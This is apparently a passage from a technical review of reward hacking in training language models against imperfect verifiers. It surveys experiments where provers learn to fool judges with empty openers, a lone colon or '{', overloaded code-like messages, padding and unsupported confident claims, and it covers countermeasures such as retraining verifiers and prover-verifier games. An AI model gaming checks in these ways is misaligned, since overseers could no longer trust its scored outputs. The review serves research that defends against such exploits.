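The reward may not distinguish correct outputs from accepted errors, but approval and correctness can still rise together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selecting for the proxy cannot cause a systematic decline in the true reward. Such a decline is also far from universal in experiments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports it in 19.3% of tests on small decision problems.

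Whether correctness falls can depend on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability drops very quickly with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, for which huge errors remain likely enough to matter. With light tails, the best policy's usefulness grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. With heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. This is reassuring for such models, but the theorem concerns rewards and usefulness that can grow without limit, so it does not rule out the collapse in the table, where no score exceeds 1.

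An imperfect verifier causes correctness to fall only when training can reach outputs that the verifier overrates and scores above typical correct answers. A developer usually cannot tell in advance whether this will happen, because ruling it out would require knowing how the verifier scores outputs that the prover does not yet write.

### Stopping before the turn

Training may also end before the pressure is high enough to do harm. In the example, a run that stopped at a pressure of 8.9 would have raised accuracy from 60% to 98.7%, and the exploit would hardly matter. Developers can even stop too early. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty that kept their policy near its starting point and found that more optimisation was better over the range they tested. The weakest penalty produced the highest gold rating, 1,122, against 357 for the strongest.

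To stop in time, however, the developer must know when true performance peaks, and approval keeps rising through that point, from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.82 in the table. Kenton and colleagues note that without ground truth a developer cannot identify the best stopping point, and that overshooting it is harmful. Copying the stopping step from a smaller model is also unsafe. In the story-writing runs with a reasoning judge, a developer who stopped the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 320, where the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked, would have trained it for about 190 steps too long.

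## How trained models exploit imperfect verifiers

In recent experiments, provers have learned to exploit four kinds of weakness in a verifier. The verifier may lack a check for some fault, reward a surface cue, fail to follow convoluted input, or defer to a confident claim that the answer is correct. These weaknesses overlap, but some are easier for a developer to fix than others.

### Missing checks

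In the access-control task of Arunkumar and colleagues, each request is described by ten features, giving 124,416 possible requests. A program can check them all to find every minimal reason for a decision, which is a set of features that determines the decision but would not if any feature were removed. An explanation's true score combines precision (the share of its cited features that belong to a minimal reason) and recall (the share of a minimal reason's features that it cites).

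The researchers degraded this exact verifier in seven ways. Three were the sufficiency-only, decision-only and random-misreading versions described earlier. Of the other four, one measured only recall, one lumped similar features together, one used an outdated policy, and one used a language model to read the explanation.

They also audited the degraded verifiers on explanations of known quality, which requires no prover, and measured selection error and the gap. Selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The gap is the verifier's score minus the true score, on average, so a positive gap means that the verifier overrates explanations.

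Suppose three features determine a decision. One explanation cites exactly those three, another cites only two of them, and a padded one cites all three plus five irrelevant features. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.55. A verifier that checks only sufficiency might give them 1, 0.6 and 1. It ranks one pair correctly, ties one and reverses one, so its selection error is 0.5. Its scores are about 0.08 too high on average, so it is optimistic.

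The table shows selection errors from the audit and the true scores that a 4-billion-parameter model reached after 150 training steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where a cell has two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
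| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 15% random misreadings | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Similar features lumped together | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes of verifier errors. Some errors led the model to pad its answers, as the recall verifier also did. The decision-only verifier removed the learning signal, and random misreadings diluted it. Errors that preserved the ranking did little or no harm. For example, a verifier with one rule missing from its policy gave scores more than 0.3 too low, but the model trained against it still reached 0.875 and 0.840.

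Random misreadings lowered the true score about as much as padding did, so the table does not show that optimistic verifiers always do more damage in total. After adjusting for selection error and for the share of training steps that taught the model anything, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error that reached the model (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). When a verifier wrongly accepts a bad explanation, it reinforces the fault, whereas wrongly rejecting a good one wastes a chance to reinforce it. Optimism also hides the damage. The recall verifier gave a final score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

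The audit predicts the type of failure better than its size. In ten runs on a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier harmed the model every time, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. Because they ran the audit behind the damage estimate after the original training runs, only the replications test it as a prediction. A developer also needs a short pilot run to measure how often the verifier gives every response in a group the same score. Still, the audit provides information that the overall error rate does not, since Egashira and colleagues found that neither this rate nor Youden's J predicts whether systematic errors will delay learning, halt it or cause a collapse.

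Checklists can also omit checks. In the medical and science experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% in both fields.

The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. A criterion is newly credited if it was not credited at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. If four newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 50%. Counting only new credits focuses the measure on what the model is currently learning.

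Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 63% to 75% in science, and it also rose in medicine. The high starting value suggests that the rate includes many ordinary verifier errors, so its growth is better evidence of exploitation than its level. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds. Across 53,447 cases, the most common error was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. For example, if a criterion required an answer to recommend taking a drug with food and to explain why, the verifier might accept the recommendation alone. Other errors included crediting claims that the answer only implied and accepting text that was merely on the right topic.

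A stronger verifier could not make up for checks missing from the checklist. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight in the checklists, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. This imbalance rewards padding, much as the sufficiency verifier did, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent it. The strong verifier did limit the loss in medicine, where overall quality fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 under the weak one.

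### Surface cues

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the known answer and the prover's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the known answer. The prover's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge consistently accepted them.

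On the GSM8K problems, the same judge accepted a lone colon 90.8% of the time. In the problem about ages, it would accept ":" as a match for the 45 in its prompt. Commercial models also accepted the colon, GPT-4o on 24.4% of GSM8K problems and Claude 4 Sonnet on 53.6% of the harder MATH problems.

Having the judge reason more did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, its average acceptance rate for such inputs on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting the larger judge's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then approves its own answer, but the experiment does not establish this.

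Improving a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers can still leave it open to exploitation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small verifier to recognise correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 iterations of training a prover against it, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The prover had learned to write a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The researchers found no such divergence with a different verifier, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

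*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that a verifier's errors average out only if candidates are produced independently of its scores, which stops being true once training begins.

Newer judges accept fewer of these inputs, but progress is uneven. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 types of empty or misleading answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each type on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, accepted "{" on 84.7% but rejected almost everything else.

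### Overload

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that used complexity instead of brevity. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact checks for details such as email identifiers and a language-model judge for free text. In search tasks, only the agent's final message to the user counts, so the reward depends heavily on how the judge interprets it.

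When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In their example, the task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The agent said it had found the person, but wrote a long template of nested conditions instead of a name. The researchers say that such strings overwhelmed the judge. The judge could also have assumed that the template would produce the right name when run, which is close to crediting a claim that the answer only implies.

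Adding a check on the style of the message stopped the exploit in later experiments. The check did not depend on the task, so the researchers did not need a separate rule for every question. They do not report how often the judge accepted the strings or how long the later runs lasted, so it is unclear how durable the fix is. The gibberish in Huang and colleagues' experiment may be a similar exploit, since it gave the verifier a long input with nothing in it to assess.

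### Confident claims

A response can also fool a verifier by claiming to be correct without showing any work. One of the strings that Lyu and colleagues tested begins "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" but contains no proof. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model used as a judge, accepted this string on about 90% of the problems. It accepted another string, which credits the answer to the writer's "advanced algorithms", on about 61%.

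Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how rewarding self-praise affects a prover. One judge scored each response on its merits, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained self-praise. Training on medical questions with the bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4. In an instruction-following experiment, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the bonus and rose to 33.3 without it. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, these results show how much harm it can do but not how common it is among judges.

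Wang and colleagues also found that self-praise took longer to spread than a simpler cue. In the instruction-following experiment, particular words that earned a bonus became common around step 116, while self-praise that earned a bonus became common only around step 478. Early in training, responses containing self-praise were less likely to do the task well, so the part of the reward for task performance discouraged it. The chosen words were slightly more common in good responses, so rewarding those responses could also make the words more common.

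### Which exploit a prover finds first

A prover can only learn to exploit the weaknesses in a verifier that it happens to trigger. Lyu and colleagues measure how often the prover writes a given pattern before training and how often the verifier wrongly accepts it, then multiply the two rates to get the pattern's "exposure". With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 0.1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.2 rewards per step, while one that appears in 2% and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 3. They predict that the pattern with the highest exposure will take over the prover's responses first.

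They tested the prediction in 36 main runs with seven judges. An exploit took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to do so was the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified the first exploit in only six. This supports the earlier argument that a rare exploit needs a large advantage in score to overtake more common outputs. It may also explain why Huang and colleagues' prover exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the model it was based on. With the same provers, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in all three runs on hard problems against the fine-tuned verifier, and in one of three against the base model.

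However, the experiment started artificially, with a prover that the researchers had already trained on data containing the 14 patterns. They did this because the untrained prover wrote one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the runs that started without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results therefore show which known exploit becomes dominant once a prover sometimes writes it, but provide little evidence about how provers find new ones.

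Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so its advantage is large. In these runs, a rewarded response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A model that doesn't exploit a verifier on easy training problems may therefore start to when the developer moves on to harder ones.

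### Exploits that depend on a frozen verifier

An exploit spreads only while the verifier keeps accepting it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it met their threshold for exploitation. A verifier that learned to reject the pattern before then could interrupt its spread. The verifier was not updated during any run in these experiments, so the evidence about which exploits would survive an update is indirect.

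Exploits that rely on surface cues seem to depend most on the verifier being frozen. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted each of their ten test inputs on at most 2.9% of the problems in any benchmark, although those inputs were not among the added examples. Overload and confident claims probably also depend on a frozen verifier, because a verifier that keeps training can learn to reject unreadable messages and unsupported assertions. But the new training data has to include the exploit or something like it. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on ordinary answers, its acceptance of confident opening claims rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

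Better training can help a verifier that applies a criterion badly, as it did with the stronger checklist verifier. But if the criterion is missing, the exploit does not depend on the verifier being frozen. A sufficiency verifier would keep approving padded explanations after any number of updates, as long as its training labels came from the same sufficiency rule. To fix this, the developer has to change what the verifier checks, for example by adding a penalty for irrelevant features.

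Even when a patch successfully blocks one exploit, the prover may simply find another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a fixed rule to block one pattern in each. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit became dominant as before. In the other two, they blocked the dominant exploit, and a different one took hold 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

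## Training the verifier on the prover's exploits

If blocking one exploit leads the prover to another, a developer may do better to keep training the verifier on whatever exploits the prover finds. Theory gives some reason to expect this to work. Anil and colleagues also reward the prover only when the verifier accepts its answer, yet they proved that their game can produce a verifier that no prover can fool. The result depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies.

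### Why the verifier should move first

In their game, each problem $x$ has a yes-or-no answer $y$, and the prover always argues for yes. It sends a message $z$, and the verifier assigns a probability $p_v$ to each answer. The players minimise these losses:

$$L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\right] \qquad L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

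Training rewards the prover for a "yes" verdict whether or not that verdict is correct, while it rewards the verifier for the correct verdict. Their objectives therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own loss by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays its best reply. The leader's strategy must give it the lowest loss possible, given how the follower will reply.

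A simplified version of one of their tasks shows why the order matters. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover argues that it is 1. The prover can send the token "1" only if the bit is 1, the token "0" only if the bit is 0, and a blank at any time. The verifier sees only the token, and its probabilities are kept between 0.01 and 0.99 so that the losses stay finite.

If the prover leads and commits to revealing the bit, the verifier gives a probability of 0.99 that the bit is 1 when it is 1, and 0.01 when it is 0. The prover's average loss is then (0.01 + 4.61) / 2 = 2.31. If the prover commits to sending blanks, the verifier can do no better than give a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69, so the prover hides the bit. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of spreading so much noise that people cannot tell what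 is true.

If the verifier leads, it can commit to outputting 0.99 for "1" and 0.01 for anything else. When the bit is 1, the prover's loss is now 4.61 if it sends a blank and 0.01 if it sends "1", so its best reply is to reveal the bit. When the bit is 0, no token helps. The verifier's loss is 0.01, the lowest possible.

It also matters when the problem appears. A verifier that chooses its strategy after seeing the problem can simply choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right. This "trivial verifier" ignores the prover and has no method that would work on another problem. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight orders:

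| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
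| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The coordination problem arises when the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends uninformative ones. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though the prover proves nothing.

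The theorem for the two successful orders has a short proof. In a complete and sound protocol, neither player has a reason to change strategy. The verifier makes no errors, and the prover already gets true claims accepted and cannot get false ones accepted. Conversely, a verifier that commits to a flawed strategy either rejects some true claim whatever the message, or accepts some false claim when given a certain message, which the prover will send. The verifier's loss is positive in both cases. It could have reduced the loss to zero by committing to a complete and sound strategy, so the flawed strategy is not an equilibrium.

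In ordinary training against a frozen verifier, the verifier also moves first, but its training did not account for the prover's response. Retraining the verifier on the prover's exploits is a way to approximately account for that response.

### Attacks on a frozen verifier

Computing a Stackelberg equilibrium often requires too much computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks with alternating updates, which can at best be expected to find a Nash equilibrium. They then had to check whether the verifier would remain accurate as the leader. Its accuracy during training was not enough evidence, because it might have learned to recognise the prover's "tell", a feature of the messages that correlates with the right answer by chance.

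They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. One attack trained the prover further. The other discarded the prover's network and adjusted the numbers in each message directly to raise the verifier's acceptance score. On both the bit task and the search for a blue plus sign, the verifier still accepted every true claim. It also rejected every false claim, except that about 1% got through on the plus-sign task when the researchers optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected no false claims at all. (The tables label these figures "precision", but precision cannot be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. They must be the share of false claims rejected, which the captions call specificity.)

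The plus-sign images were only 10 × 10 pixels. The results come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that best withstood the attack, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that training can reach a nearly sound protocol on a small task, but not that it does so reliably.

### Tasks without an error-free protocol

The theorem assumes that some available verifier makes no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a verifier which never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in the class NP, whose yes-answers have short written proofs. The assumption excludes even the coin-toss proof described earlier, which has a small chance of accepting a false claim.

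Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its worst error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. They argue that once errors are possible, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, and vice versa. Their example of an equilibrium that isn't valid contains a mistake, because the prover in it could gain by switching strategy, but a simpler case supports the conclusion.

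Suppose that 20% of claims are true, 10% are false in an unusual way and 70% are false in a common way. Check A passes the true claims and the unusual false ones. Check B passes the true claims and the common false ones. A verifier that chooses between A and B by coin toss accepts every true claim and half of each kind of false claim, so repeated tosses would expose the false ones. But the strategy with the lowest average loss is to apply A two-thirds of the time and reject every claim the rest of the time. This strategy accepts true claims and unusual false ones equally often, so its verdicts do not distinguish between them. A verifier that minimises average loss can therefore fail on a rare kind of problem, and a prover would have a strong incentive to look for such problems.

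Hammond and Adam-Day instead have the verifier minimise its worst-case loss and let it question the prover. They prove that, under these rules, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria. The worst case is hard to train on, though, because it may not occur in the training data.

They also compared protocols on Python programs, some with a subtle bug, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The two protocols in which the verifier asks questions and the provers don't compete improved accuracy most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They fine-tuned the models on selected exchanges instead of using reinforcement learning, which tested the verifier less than sustained optimisation against its score would have.

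### Iterative Goodharting

Kirchner and colleagues tested repeated retraining with language models from the GPT-4 family and the approval-only reward $V(x,z)$. They call the procedure iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. They expanded a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave half of the problems to the verifier and half to the prover. Training then went as follows:

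1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover on its score until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%.
3. Have the prover's checkpoints from the whole run solve the verifier's problems, and keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
4. Mix these solutions into the verifier's training data, keeping the number of solutions per problem constant.
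5. Restart both models from their original weights and repeat.

Only the verifier's data changes between rounds. Sampling from the whole run gives the verifier examples of exploits at different stages of development, as well as correct solutions in the prover's current style.

The equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions matter because this game has a bad equilibrium in which the prover is always wrong and the verifier always rejects. The verifier then makes no mistakes, and the prover cannot raise its score by changing its answers. On balanced data, a verifier that treated every solution alike would do no better than chance.

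The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not cover this game, because their prover defends a claim that is already true or false, whereas a prover solving mathematics problems chooses which answer to defend. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for such provers, but it requires a reward that depends on correctness as well as the verifier's approval. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether retraining the verifier helps when the reward depends only on its approval.

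The verifiers ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size. The prover generally took more steps to over-optimise in later rounds, but sometimes took fewer with a verifier a thousandth of its size. Verifiers between three-thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's size gained most from retraining. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for the full 8,000 steps without collapsing. Larger verifiers also led to higher peak accuracy in the prover.

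Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size or smaller gained less, as did the verifier the same size as the prover. For a related experiment, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also caution that they tuned the data mix at only one verifier size, so some of these differences may come from the settings.

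The retrained verifiers had learned more than a list of old exploits. In one test, the researchers mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and picked the one that the verifier scored highest. With a verifier three-thousandths of the prover's size, the pick was correct more often in later rounds. However, the verifiers became more robust only in some cases against provers trained specifically to write convincing wrong solutions.

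These results are good evidence that a learning verifier can delay over-optimisation even when the prover's reward measures only approval, but they do not show that the final verifiers are sound. The experiment uses ground truth to label the verifier's training examples and to determine when each round ends, so it provides little evidence about tasks without an answer key. It also does not test a prover that keeps its weights between rounds, since each new prover has to discover exploits from scratch.

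Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the procedure made solutions easier for people to judge. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to assess each solution, and their accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, and verifiers that small gained little from retraining. The solutions also came from the end of each round, after the prover's accuracy had collapsed. A developer would want to use solutions from when the prover's accuracy peaked, and the pilot is therefore weak evidence either way about those.

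### Keeping old data and restarting the prover

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several versions of this procedure on general instructions to find which parts matter most. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. A proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these comparisons, and a policy with 410 million parameters then trained on the proxy's score for 6,000 steps.

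In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from their original weights kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. Improvement slowed after the third round, and every version still over-optimised slightly.

Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Part of the benefit may come from having more data. But the versions that kept the amount of data constant also improved substantially over the first round, so fresh examples of the policy's behaviour seem to help too.

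Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this partly to prolonged optimisation, which had made the policy's outputs less varied. Improving the verifier may therefore not repair a prover that has already over-optimised.

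A developer can also search for exploits before training a prover. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an attack that looks for responses that a reward model scores above ordinary ones and that have a high uncertainty score, computed using a second reward model. The researchers treat these responses as bad without consulting an answer key, add about 1,000 of them to the training data, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, though this only shows that the reward model withstands that particular attack.

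In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to rewrite another model's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The rewriting model and the verifier both restarted each round. When instructed to deceive, the rewriting model needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. This matches the pattern in iterative Goodharting, but the game had only two rounds and its reward was not based on approval alone.

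### Verifiers that help to label their own data

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied joint training to olympiad-level proofs, where checking the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is right. Experts first scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict these scores and list the flaws in each proof. They then trained the prover, which they call a generator, on the verifier's scores. As the prover improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to check, and they used these to retrain the verifier.

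The prover also has to assess its own proof. If the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures the quality of the self-assessment. Suppose the verifier finds a fatal flaw. A prover that called its proof perfect would earn nothing, while one that described the flaw accurately would earn up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment can earn 1. But so can a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly accepts, if the prover also calls it correct. The extra term therefore encourages honesty only about errors that the verifier can detect.

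The verifier could also exploit its own reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing problems that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the cited problems were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs. The meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so the gain may partly reflect training the verifier to get high ratings from it.

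To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every problem the verifier reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two training iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

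Repeated checking works best against errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis had an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, all 30 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if an exploit fools the verifier every time, the process labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

According to human expert graders, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This is strong evidence that training against a learned verifier can produce correct proofs on difficult problems. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation. The system generated and checked many candidate proofs for each problem, which may have filtered out bad proofs that the prover would otherwise have submitted. The final scores also don't show whether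 correctness fell at some point during training.

Human work could provide a check that does not depend on the verifier's judgement. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) proposes training a discriminator on human demonstrations alongside the prover, and rewarding the prover based on both the discriminator and the verifier. The discriminator might penalise exploits that look unlike human work, but also correct solutions in an unusual style.

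Joint training can fail even if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them, using test results as ground truth for both tasks. The researchers warn that if both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may drift towards writing empty programs, because it can easily identify them as wrong and so earn the verification reward. This resembles the bad equilibrium in which the prover is always wrong and the verifier always rejects. To prevent this drift, they train verification only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

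## Rewarding approval together with correctness

In iterative Goodharting, the prover gets the same reward for a wrong solution as for a correct one with the same verifier score, however good the verifier becomes. In their main experiments, Kirchner and colleagues added correctness to the prover's reward. They also used the helpful and sneaky roles so that each new verifier would train on convincing solutions, both correct and wrong.

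### Two conditions on the reward

They write the reward as $r(v,q)$, where $v$ is the verifier's approval, between 0 and 1. The value $q$ is 1 if the solution's correctness matches the prover's role and 0 if it does not. A correct solution from the helpful prover and a wrong one from the sneaky prover both have $q = 1$. The theory requires two things of the reward, called here the role condition and the approval condition:

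$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2 \qquad \text{(role)}$$

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2 \qquad \text{(approval)}$$

The role condition requires that any solution that matches the role earns more than any solution that does not, regardless of the verifier's approval. The approval condition requires that, among solutions that match the role, those with higher approval earn more. A simple reward that meets both conditions is $r = v + 2q$, where $v$ is the verifier's approval, from 0 to 1, and $q$ is 1 if the solution matches the role and 0 otherwise. Solutions that match the role then earn between 2 and 3, and all others earn at most 1.

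The approval-only reward, $r = v$, breaks the role condition because it does not depend on $q$. A helpful prover would receive a reward of 0.9 for a wrong solution with an approval of 0.9, but only 0.1 for a correct solution with an approval of 0.1.

Suppose the problem about ages had only two possible solutions, one ending in 45 and the other in 75. The verifier accepts or rejects each one, and its loss is the share of submitted solutions that it misjudges.

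| Verifier's strategy | Loss under approval-only reward | Loss with helpful and sneaky roles |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 0 if the prover submits 45, 1 if it submits 75 | 0.5 |
| Reject both | 0 if the prover submits 75, 1 if it submits 45 | 0.5 |
| Accept 45, reject 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 75, reject 45 | 1 | 1 |

Under the approval-only reward, the prover gets the same reward for either solution if the verifier treats them alike. If the prover happens to choose 45, the verifier has no loss from accepting both, although it would also accept 75. If the prover happens to choose 75, the verifier has no loss from rejecting both, and no correct solution can ever pass. In either case, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy.

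With assigned roles, the helpful prover always submits 45 and the sneaky prover always submits 75. The verifier now has to judge both solutions, and it avoids all loss only if it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one.

The role condition alone is enough in this game, but the approval condition matters once there is a second wrong solution. Suppose the verifier accepts 45 and 75 but rejects 36. A sneaky prover that received the same reward for any wrong solution might submit 36 every time, and training would never expose the verifier's mistake about 75. If the sneaky prover is also rewarded for approval, it submits 75.

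The helpful prover has the same incentive to win the verifier's approval. If a verifier rejects a correct solution because it is badly laid out, the helpful prover gets more reward for writing a clearer one that the verifier accepts. Completeness requires only that one correct solution to each problem can pass, so a verifier can reject correct solutions whose layout makes them hard for it to check. The game could therefore produce solutions that are easier to follow.

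### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough to make the game's equilibria useful. They show in Theorem 1 that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, a verifier, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover can form an equilibrium if and only if the verifier and the helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness.

In one direction, the proof is straightforward. If the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones, it has no loss, and neither prover can earn more by writing something else. In the other direction, the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, and each possible flaw leads to a contradiction:

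- If the helpful prover gave a wrong solution to some problem, it could earn more by switching to a correct one, because of the role condition.
- If the verifier did not fully accept the helpful prover's correct solution, its loss would be positive.
- If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover would submit that solution or a better-scoring wrong one, because of the approval condition, and the verifier's loss would again be positive.

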